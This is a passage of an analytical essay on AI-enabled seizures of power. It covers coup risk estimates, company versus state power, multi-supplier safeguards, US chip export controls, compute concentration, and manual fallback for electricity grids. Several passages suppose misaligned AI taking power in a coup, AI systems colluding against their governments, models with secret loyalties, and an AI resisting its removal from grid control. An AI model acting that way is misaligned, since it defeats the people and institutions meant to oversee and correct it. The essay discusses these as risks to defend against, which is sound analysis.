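The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, arrives this century. It also assumes that developers solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance of both would put the overall risk from this source at about 14% (0.23 × 0.6). The 23% combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the model makes the reasoning easier to check but adds no evidence. The threshold of 25 people is strict enough that a ruling party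 whose central committee had 200 members, all with a real say, would not count.

*By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that whoever controls superintelligence can defeat any opposition, so a global dictatorship follows by default even if a democracy builds superintelligence first. In its example, an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs the training of the first superintelligence and decides to seize power. This assumes that one system is far ahead of every other and that one official can direct it alone. If either assumption is wrong, the conclusion is much less certain.

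More than half of the risk in nonplus's estimate involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can notice when a company in its own country is gaining too much power and can step in. The US order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 is a small example. A head of government already commands the army and the police, and doesn't have to get past a more powerful body at home.

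*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that governments will keep this advantage. Cotra argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, first to fix software before hackers exploit it and eventually to defend whole countries. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, but if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of that length could mean a huge difference in capability.

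Suppose, for illustration, that one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 19% more capable. If capability doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes the leader's AI eight times as capable.

The police and the army might then have only the company's AI to protect them from that same AI. Cotra writes that if the AI obeyed the chief executive, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the whole US government. The company could also keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

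A company might instead grow so rich that governments could no longer constrain it. According to 80,000 Hours, no company today earns as much as 1% of world GDP, but one that kept growing faster than everyone else would eventually have over 99% of all resources. By the share formula, a company that started with 1% and grew 20 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world would reach half in 23 years and 99% in 46. With a gap of 100 points, it would reach half in about five years and 99% in about nine. So unless growth became explosive, governments would have decades to tax the company or break it up.

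Cotra and nonplus could both be right, because they describe different stages. A government can stop a company while it knows what the company has built and can manage without the company. But a company that suddenly gained a lead in AI could build things the government didn't know about and become indispensable before the government had decided what to do.

Cotra suggests two rules. The first would require AI companies to sell anyone the same models they use internally, so that no company could keep a vastly superior workforce to itself. The second would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them differently. The first rule is risky because a model that could help a company overpower a state could also help other buyers do harm. The 80,000 Hours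 profile therefore suggests sharing the best AI widely when that is safe, and otherwise only with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors.

Both of Cotra's rules need someone outside the company to check compliance. US policy has moved in another direction. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

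### Why a seizure of power might last

A coup in one country would not give anyone control of the future, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the gap between the two might be large. People who make this argument fear that a group that did gain control of the future could never be removed.

If AI did all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would achieve nothing, and a ruler would have no generals who might stage a coup.

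Dictators die, and their successors often change course. A government run by AI could go on applying a dead ruler's values indefinitely, because computers can copy a model exactly, check the copy against the original, and restore it if anything has changed.

New technology has also undermined ruling groups. In Millidge's history, factories weakened the landowners, and 80,000 Hours notes that the printing press helped shift power from the church to city merchants. A regime with superintelligent researchers might find most of the useful inventions, and then nobody could surprise it with a new one. It could also forbid everyone else to do research. If it ruled the whole world, no foreign power could overthrow it.

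These mechanisms are less secure than they sound. A ruler's values have to be specific enough to guide decisions in situations the ruler never imagined, and different AI systems might interpret them differently. If 25 people share power, each with loyal AI, they may turn against one another. Nobody knows whether useful invention ever runs out. Even perfect enforcement at home would not protect a regime from a rival state with equally good AI, so permanent rule seems to require control of nearly the whole world. A regime without that control might still last for centuries.

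### Who could stop it

Rival AI developers are an obstacle as long as they stay close to the leader. AI research might stop accelerating and let them catch up. Companies might also come to depend less on expensive training and more on giving models extra computing power when they answer, which could allow more firms to compete. But governments can't easily keep companies evenly matched, as Cotra observes, and a tighter race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe. Competition among companies also wouldn't help much against a head of government who could give orders to all of them.

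Other states could resist a company, or a regime that had taken over a neighbour. No country accounts for more than a quarter of world GDP, so a regime in any one country would start with most of the world's economy outside its control. But rivalry between states also adds to the danger. It may push armies to deploy AI before anyone has properly tested whom it obeys. An autocracy overtaking the democracies is also one of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimate.

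Courts depend on others to carry out their rulings. A judge can order the treasury to resume payments, but the order achieves little if the person who stopped the payments controls the only system that can make them. Courts can do more if they act earlier, for example by striking down an arrangement that gives one official sole command of a ministry's AI.

A plotter who uses AI needs fewer accomplices, so fewer people can report the plot. AI companies that automate their own research will also have fewer employees who might notice something odd about a model. Legal protection for whistleblowers is therefore most useful now, while many people still work on each new model.

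The risk of losing control to the AI might deter cautious plotters. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. A misaligned system could then very easily take power for itself. A reckless plotter might go ahead anyway, and the coup could become an AI takeover.

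AI could also make citizens harder to deceive. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a good scenario in which people use AI agents to check politicians' statements against the evidence and what they said before. This would help much more against a politician who needs votes than against one with an army of loyal machines.

Attempts to stop one group from seizing power can make it easier for another. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to grab power but easier for officials. If nonplus is right about heads of government, a law that gave a president sole control over the most capable models could increase the total risk even if it eliminated the danger from companies. One of Cotra's readers, who posts as Linch, thinks that partial or full nationalisation of AI companies is much more likely than a company overpowering the state.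 The executive branch might then decide what the models value and when to release them. Dividing oversight among a legislature, courts and independent auditors would avoid giving one office all the control, but it would slow decisions in an emergency.

### Buying from several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers, and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A government could apply the same principle to AI that runs electricity grids, payments and public records. The aim is to prevent one company's chief executive, or one person with access to its training process, from gaining control of all these systems at once.

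Whether this works depends on how the government combines the systems. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of selling a model with a secret loyalty, independently of the others. If each supplier runs the grid in one region, the chance that at least one region has a disloyal system is 27%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. Each system would control only a third of the grid, but a blackout in one region can spread to the others. If two of the three systems must approve every large payment or change to a record, a plotter needs two disloyal systems. The chance that at least two are disloyal is 2.8%, and the chance that two are loyal to the same person is lower still.

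The suppliers may not be independent, however. They might train their models on similar data, rent space in the same data centres or use chips from one manufacturer. If there were a 5% chance that a single flaw or intruder compromised all three models, requiring two approvals could not reduce the risk below 5%. Cotra also warns that if the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed. Systems from two suppliers could cooperate in the same way inside one ministry.

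A second supplier is also a fallback if one company withdraws its model or the government decides to drop it, as the Pentagon set out to do with Claude in 2026 after a dispute with Anthropic. To take over quickly, the second system must already have access to the data, security clearance and enough computing power to do the whole job. A ministry could test whether the system is ready by regularly switching between suppliers. But the ministry would have to pay for capacity it seldom used, and each extra system would give hackers another way in.

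All of this requires suppliers whose models are about equally capable. If one company pulled far ahead, its rivals' models might be unable to work out what its model was doing, so requiring their approval for its decisions would offer little protection. A government could keep the leading model out of its grids and payment systems and accept slower or more expensive service. That would be easier to justify for civilian systems than for the military, where another country might gain an advantage by using the better model.

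## Chips, data centres and the electricity they use

A second AI system can replace the first only if there are enough chips to run it, and very few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for advanced AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to build. Three companies make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Google and Amazon design competing AI chips, but they also need TSMC. Any of these suppliers, or a government with authority over one of them, could refuse many customers at once.

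The owner of a data centre can cut off most users of its AI chips remotely, because they reach the chips over the internet. A company that stops selling chips can't control the ones its customers already have. At Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, SpaceX's AI business owns the chips, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use them, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Anthropic therefore relies on a competitor's hardware for part of its work, but it also has access to a very large Amazon site, so losing Colossus 2 would hurt it without shutting it down.

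A 2021 case that involved no AI shows how quickly a provider can cut off a customer. After the riot at the US Capitol, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before removing it from its servers. Only Amazon or a court could reverse the decision, and a judge refused Parler's request to order the service restored. Parler was offline for five weeks before it came back with a smaller hosting company. An outage that long would do far more harm to a pension system than to a social network.

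### Who owns the largest sites

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. In November 2026, the largest site in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* was one that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 was second with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was third with 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Roughly one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the true order of these three sites could differ. Colossus 2 has newer chips and leads in computing capacity.

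Few organisations can afford to compete at this scale. Epoch AI estimates that the Colossus 2 data centre has cost $35.8 billion so far, and expects the figure to reach $58 billion in early 2027. It also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a company that held the record and then could not buy any more chips would have less than a tenth of the record capacity two years later. A supplier can therefore do a lot of damage to a company just by continuing to refuse it new chips.

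No owner is far ahead of the others, however. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX have all held the record in those two years. The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, only about one and a half times the planned size of Colossus 2, which ranks fifth. A customer turned away by one of these companies could try the other four. But all five sites are in the United States, and a government that can give orders to every owner has power that no single owner has.

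### Owners who generate their own electricity

A data centre that needs a city's worth of power would ordinarily depend on a utility, and the utility and its regulator could set conditions. Some owners are arranging their power supply in ways that would prevent this. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) looked at more than 350 proposed campuses of over 100 megawatts and found that developers of the largest intend to build and run their own power supply, off the grid. Others plan to combine grid power with smaller generators on site. Some of these campuses will never be built. Colossus 2 already relies partly on its own generation. To get power quickly, its owner installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there.

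Technology companies also secure electricity through long contracts. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island for 20 years, which gave the owner a reason to restart it. Amazon has contracted for up to 1,920 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania until 2042. That plant was already running, so a factory or town that wants the same power in 2035 will have to find it elsewhere.

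A data centre that generates its own electricity is harder for outsiders to restrain. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets the grid operator cut off large new data centres in an emergency, but this has little effect on a campus that doesn't draw power from the grid. Perez counted the chips and the electricity supply as separate places to halt an AI agent, so when one company owns both, outsiders have one fewer place to intervene.

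Neighbours may still be better off if a data centre campus generates its own power, because it competes less with them for grid power. The owner still depends on someone else's gas pipeline, and on spare parts and permits for its turbines, and a power station is hard to hide. A government willing to send inspectors or police can shut the station down, but it loses the quieter option of asking the utility to cut off the campus.

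### What the United States gained by refusing chips to China

The American effort to keep advanced AI chips from China is the longest-running test of this source of power. People are refusing to sell the hardware and no AI system is in charge, so the effort tests only whether dependence on compute gives power to whoever controls the supply.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred the sale to China of Nvidia's best AI chips and of the tools for making comparable ones. Nvidia responded with slower versions that fell just inside the limits. New rules in October 2023 banned those as well, and Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory.

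Policy then changed several times. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20, which stopped the trade, and in July it said it would grant licences. Nvidia sold no H20 chips in China in the quarter between those two decisions, according to Geopolitechs' newsletter article *Huawei Executive*. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, and rules for case-by-case approval followed in January. In December 2026 Nvidia still could not sell its most advanced chips in China.

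The controls have had a large effect on how much compute China has. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of its largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible from space to work out how much power the buildings could use, then estimated which chips Huawei would have had available to fill them. They estimate that Horinger has the capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. This is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of it is only 13% of Colossus 2's capacity. The figures below combine their work with Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry, and the two ratios are simple divisions.

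| | Colossus 2 | Huawei Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 946 MW | 170 MW |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 1,180 | about 480 |
| Estimated cost | $35.8 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | about $32,000 | about $79,000 |
| Projected capacity | 1,824,000 (early 2027) | 141,000 (early 2028) |

Huawei gets less than half as much computing from each megawatt and pays about two and a half times as much for it. China has plenty of electricity, so the lower efficiency matters less there than it would in Europe. The shortage of chips matters more. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each has about 0.76 times the computing capacity of an H100, so together they have roughly three-fifths of the capacity of Colossus 2.

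Memory explains much of the gap between Nvidia and Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, and this advantage should grow to nine times by 2028. Multiplying these ratios suggests that Huawei's output of computing power is around 0.5% of Nvidia's now and will be around 1% in 2028. Huawei could build so many chips earlier partly because it had stockpiled foreign memory before the 2024 rule. Such stockpiles delay a ban's effect and can make it look like a failure in its first year.

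Relaxing the export controls would undo much of this. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep the controls, calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The US government could therefore give up several years of advantage with one decision, and the H20 episode shows that such decisions can change within three months.

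### How China adapted

Chinese developers stayed close to the frontier despite having less compute. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, a little over two years after the first export controls, for models it had trained on a slower type of chip that Nvidia made for export. Chinese companies also learned to get more out of each chip. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, mentions processing many users' requests together and dividing the work of reading a request and writing the answer between different machines.

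Moving to Chinese chips has been slower. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Huawei's hardware had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still answered most requests on Western chips. Software was part of the trouble. Epoch AI found that the programs developers need for Chinese chips were unstable and poorly documented, and it expected developers to keep preferring Western chips for training while they could get them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how Chinese chips were first adopted for running finished models, which is easier than training them. In September 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* reported that the company intended to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in its own data centre. By December, DeepSeek said that chips from the same family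 were handling substantial live traffic.

In August 2025, a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American curbs. The curbs clearly still limited how many chips those firms could get, but the claim is more reasonable if it means that a determined Chinese company could find enough chips to keep competing.

Some of those chips came from smugglers. Nvidia long denied that its most advanced products were reaching China this way, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he now believed they were. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes one suspected route. Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, was diverting chips. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips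 at its data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with the rules and told senators that it cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. Nobody at the hearing could say how many chips had been smuggled, so it is hard to judge how much the smuggling matters.

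Chinese developers can also rent American chips that they can't buy. Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* records Tim Scott, the committee's chair, referring to reports of Chinese companies using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Scott wants to stop both remote use and smuggling, but they have opposite effects on the power to cut off access. Nobody in Washington can switch off a smuggled chip in Shenzhen, but the owner of a rented chip in Malaysia could cut off the customer in a day, as Amazon did to Parler. Letting a rival rent computing power might therefore preserve more power over it than forcing it to build its own. The owner would have to know who the customer was, though, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't enforce its own rules until providers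 have to check who their customers are.

China also had leverage, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into motors, weapons and electronics. SemiAnalysis reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales before China would resume its shipments of essential materials. The United States could still restrict chips after that, but it had to take China's response into account.

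US chip controls have limited the quantity of China's AI chips for four years, and on Epoch AI's projections they will do so until at least 2028. But they kept China from building models close to the best American ones for at most about two years. They also gave Beijing and Huawei a strong reason to develop alternatives, and lifting the controls wouldn't remove it.

### Could a lead in compute become permanent?

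China had years to adapt, but people who worry about a rapid acceleration in AI think the next target might not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, followed by a burst of industrial growth. People and institutions would not speed up to match. The paper compares their position to living through that century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A year-long merger review would span ten years' worth of technical change.

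A company or country with a temporary lead in AI could turn it into lasting ownership of physical resources that are hard to duplicate. It would have its AI design better chip factories, and use the profits to reserve memory, refined metals, turbines and the sites with the best access to power. When its rivals developed equally good AI a year or two later, they would have little left to run it on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also expects races to grab unowned resources in space. It recommends ensuring beforehand that data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain are spread across democratic countries.

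A lead grows only if the leader gets a more than proportional share of each new round of resources. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as its rival, the two divide each new generation of chips in the ratio R^k, and old chips soon become worthless. Then R^k becomes their new ratio of compute. If the leader starts with 1.5 times as much compute and k is 1.5, it has about 22 times as much after five generations. If k is 1, it still has 1.5 times as much, and if k is 0.5, the two are practically equal.

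There is little sign so far of one American company pulling far ahead of the others. Different companies keep taking the record for the largest site, and their plans for 2028 are similar in size. Suppliers also have reason to prevent one company from dominating, since a chip maker with only one customer can't use competing buyers to negotiate better terms.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements in AI methods help more as training runs get larger. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. Whoever owns more compute would then gain more from the same technique, even if everyone knew it.

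Construction is also slow compared with software. Huawei's buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the first shell to full operation, and Quartz (2026) reports that even Colossus 2, the fastest of the very large projects, had a 12-month target for reaching a gigawatt. Robots might speed up construction, but they would have to be built first. The sites are also visible from orbit, which Cottier and Bye's method depends on, so a rival government would have some time to see a resource grab under way.

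A host government can cancel an owner's title to a mine or a power station because the state keeps the ownership records. In the twentieth century, one oil-producing country after another nationalised oil companies' fields. Buying up resources around the world would therefore give permanent control only to an owner that could also stop governments from taking them back, which would depend on military force. This protection is missing when a state seizes resources on its own territory, since there is no separate host government to take them back.

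### The same ability from fewer chips

Control of chips is worth less if rivals need fewer of them each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a common scale. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, α describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50%. With all models on one scale, the researchers could compare an old model that used a lot of computing with a newer one that did as well on less. They estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an earlier estimate of threefold.

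Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, then about 18 months from now Horinger could train a model that needs all of Colossus 2 today, in a run of the same length. If they become three times as efficient each year, it would take nearly two and a half years to reach that point. This assumes that Huawei's customers learn of the new methods, which the leading American companies mostly keep secret. Better algorithms alone don't close the gap, because Colossus 2 will be training more advanced models by then.

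Ho and colleagues found only a small gap between the ten best models, which came from several companies. The models lay within 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the frontier advanced 0.55 units a year, or about four months of progress. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come mostly from China and are some months behind the best American ones. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model from somebody who already has a copy, so it gives many users a fallback if they are cut off from other models, as Anthropic's customers were in June 2026, though they would still need chips to run it.

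New figures from Anthropic suggest that building a strong model takes less computing power than outsiders had assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Horinger's chips can together perform at most 1.6 × 10^20 simple operations a second. A training run that used 30% of that would reach 10^26 in 24 days, or in about seven weeks with the more precise arithmetic that developers often prefer. This rough calculation assumes that Huawei's chips can work together reliably on one job, which has been a weakness. Even so, a site with 7% of Colossus 2's capacity seems large enough to train a strong model.

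The disclosure worried people who hope to control AI by monitoring compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed to Plan A, a proposal that would publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If 10^26 operations or fewer can produce a dangerous model, many clusters are big enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more, and guessed that one used 3 × 10^26. If he is right, the inspectors would have about seven more months, the time it takes the requirement to fall from 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 at a rate of sixfold a year.

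### Who can run the most agents

Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. After training a model, a developer still needs chips to run each copy of it and to carry out experiments for the next model.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company's recent speed-up owes more to extra chips for research, and less to help from AI, than an outside assessment had concluded. The argument uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in software is proportional to

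(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Under this formula, a laboratory with 7% of a rival's research compute and an equally good staff would progress about 30% as fast (0.07^0.45 ≈ 0.3). Clever researchers could make up some of the difference. But if AI agents do the research, labour also depends on chips. If labour too falls to 7% of the rival's, the laboratory progresses only 7% as fast. Automation would therefore remove the main way a group with little compute can compensate, though the formula is a simplification that nobody has tested under such conditions.

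Efficiency gains don't reduce the advantage of owning more chips, as they do in training. If a new method halves the number of chips that an agent needs, every owner who knows the method can run twice as many agents, and an owner with 14 times as many chips as a rival can still run 14 times as many agents. The AI-enabled coup that Davidson and colleagues describe relies on many copies of a model replacing soldiers and officials. Open-weight models could give everyone agents of the same quality, which would make the number of chips matter more.

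Many important tasks don't need large numbers of AI agents, though. A treasury has a fixed number of payments to make, and a thousand extra agents would not improve them. A country with its own modest data centre and a downloaded model could keep its ministries working after a foreign provider cut them off, if it had practised switching over. It would do much worse in a contest such as finding software flaws, where the side with more agents can check more code.

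## Electricity grids and the return to manual control

If engineers had to switch off an AI system that was running an electricity grid, something else would have to take over within seconds, because people use electricity almost at the instant power stations produce it. By comparison, a ministry that lost its AI supplier might have days to switch to another model.

### How a control room balances supply and demand

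In most regions, one company or public body runs the high-voltage network. Its controllers have to keep supply equal to demand without overloading any line. They judge the balance by the grid's frequency, which should be 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. Large generators spin in step with this frequency. When people use more power than power stations produce, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When people use less, the frequency rises.

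A simplified equation gives the speed of the fall:

rate of change = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S).

Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the shortfall in power, S is the total capacity of the spinning generators, and H is the number of seconds their stored energy could supply that capacity. If a 1,500-megawatt power station fails on an isolated grid where S is 30,000 megawatts and H is 4 seconds, the frequency falls by about 0.3 hertz a second. In a little over three seconds it drops from 50 hertz to 49, the point at which European grids start cutting off customers automatically. No human controller could find the fault and start another power station in that time.

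Machines therefore took over the fastest tasks decades ago, long before modern AI.

| Task | Time available | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a faulty line | About a tenth of a second | Protective relays beside the line |
| Stop a fall in frequency | Seconds | Governors, which raise a power station's output when frequency falls, and some batteries |
| Bring frequency back to normal | Seconds to minutes | A central program that adjusts selected power stations every few seconds |
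| Choose the cheapest safe mix of power stations | Five minutes in most US markets | Optimisation software, with controllers watching |
| Reroute power or deal with an emergency | Minutes to hours | Controllers |
| Plan the next day | Hours | Electricity markets and planners, using forecasts |

Controllers spend much of their time checking whether the grid would survive the loss of any single line or power station, and they rearrange it if it wouldn't. In an emergency, they can also order power cut to a whole district.

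Manual control of a grid has always included some automation. A grid company that removed an AI system would go back to relying on its human controllers and on older automatic devices that follow fixed rules. The company needs both, and it could lose the controllers by letting staff go or the devices by replacing them.

### Where AI advises and where it acts

Most of the uses that utilities and researchers described in 2025 and 2026 are advisory. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, is working with Google on AI-driven forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* describes how AI weather models help utilities trim trees near power lines and send out repair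 crews before a storm. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT and researchers at MIT are using machine learning to plan new grid connections, for which data centres have increased demand. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, describes this as planning work, which takes place long before anyone operates the equipment.

Other projects bring AI closer to the control room. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a research system in which a language model works with a simulated copy of the network to support controllers' decisions. Anyone can download the code and connect it to a language model running on their own computers, so a grid company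 that did this would not depend on an outside AI provider that could withdraw its model.

A grid company can fairly easily stop using advice of this kind. If a demand forecast becomes unreliable, the company can return to its previous method and pay for more reserve power to cover that method's larger errors. The change might take a day, provided someone has kept the old method running. Advice is harder to give up when time is short. A controller with two minutes to prevent an overload may not have time to consider any remedies except those on the screen.

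Software already controls some equipment at the edges of the grid. Tesla's Autobidder has for years bid large batteries into electricity markets and sent them commands to charge or discharge. Other companies do something similar with home batteries and electric cars. Each device is small, but a company that controls many of them has some power over the grid. For example, a million car chargers drawing 7 kilowatts each would use 7,000 megawatts, more than all of Portugal was using just before its blackout in April 2025. Few cars charge at the same time, though. The continental European grid keeps reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, which is about what 430,000 cars would draw if they all charged at once.

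Utilities have a practical reason to keep AI in an advisory role. An expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. Regulators want a second-by-second account of who did what after a blackout, and a utility has to be able to explain an AI system's actions to defend them. This restraint may weaken as record-keeping improves. Utility Dive reports that auditors in New York who examined utilities' use of AI have already warned of risk in a "growing dependency".

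### Ukraine in 2015

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three electricity distributors in western and central Ukraine. The attack shows what can happen when a company suddenly loses control of the software that runs its network, although no AI was involved and nobody had delegated anything to the hackers.

The hackers had spent months inside the companies' computer systems and stolen staff passwords for remote login. On the day of the attack, they took over the controllers' screens and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. At one company, a controller watched the cursor move across the screen by itself. He tried to take it back, but the hackers logged him out and changed his password. They also wiped computers, and they flooded a telephone line with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage.

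The companies got the power back in one to six hours by sending staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand. The hackers had no way to stop an engineer from working a switch, even though they could lock controllers out of the computers.

Full recovery took much longer. The hackers had overwritten the built-in software of devices that carried commands to some substations, so the breakers there no longer responded to the control room. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* (2016) that more than two months later the control centres were still not fully working and workers had to operate some breakers by hand. The distributors could supply electricity this way, but they needed more workers, and another fault would have been harder to handle.

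The Ukrainian distributors could fall back on manual control partly because their old-fashioned network had hand-operated switches and staff who knew where they were. Zetter noted that many American utilities had no such backup, so the same attack could have taken longer to repair there. The hackers also left after a few hours. An AI system that opposed its removal might keep issuing commands, and engineers would have to disconnect it from the breakers before taking manual control.

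### Restarting Spain and Portugal

Ukraine's distributors could reconnect their customers quickly because the national transmission grid was still working. On 28 April 2025 the whole grid of mainland Spain and Portugal went down, so neither country had a working national grid from which to restore supply.

The first power stations disconnected at 12:32, and everything was off about 90 seconds later. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, according to Digital Substation's summary of the official investigation. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the findings of a 49-expert panel, which blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and the rapid disconnection of power stations. Voltage is roughly the electrical pressure on the lines, and equipment disconnects itself if the pressure gets too high.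 As power stations disconnected, the voltage rose further, causing more to disconnect.

AI did not cause any of this. The controllers had all the legal authority they needed but only about a minute and a half to use it, which shows that a right to intervene is of little use during the failure itself.

Restarting a grid from nothing is called a black start. It is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start up, for their pumps, fans and control systems. The work goes roughly like this:

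1. A few stations that can start by themselves, often hydroelectric ones, use batteries or a diesel generator to get going.
2. Controllers connect each of them to a short stretch of line and a small number of customers. They add customers in blocks, since too many at once would stop the generator again.
3. The station sends power to larger stations nearby so that they can start too. The result is an island, a small grid that balances its own supply and demand.
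4. Controllers match the frequency and voltage of two islands and join them together. If the match is poor, the equipment may disconnect again.
5. They repeat this until the islands have merged into one grid, and reconnect it to neighbouring countries.

By 15:30 Spain had eight such islands, according to Power Peak Digest. Some of the first attempts had failed, and some lines kept disconnecting. Portugal's transmission system was fully back at 00:22, nearly 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at 04:00, after nearly 15 and a half hours. Hydroelectric stations and power from France and Morocco helped the recovery, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators.

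The companies that ran the grids kept their authority throughout, but to use it they needed power stations that could start without outside electricity, telephones that worked without mains power, neighbouring grids with electricity to spare, and staff trained for an event most of them had never seen. European rules require the voice links used in a restart to work for at least 24 hours without outside power. An AI system that helped with the restart would need the same protection for its computers and data links. Otherwise it might be unavailable when controllers relied on it most, and they can't pause a grid while they work out what to do, as a stock exchange can halt trading.

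A continent-wide failure would be worse than the Iberian one, because no neighbour could help. If many countries ran their grids with the same AI model and had to remove it at the same time, each would have to restart with its own power stations and staff.

### Why skills fade

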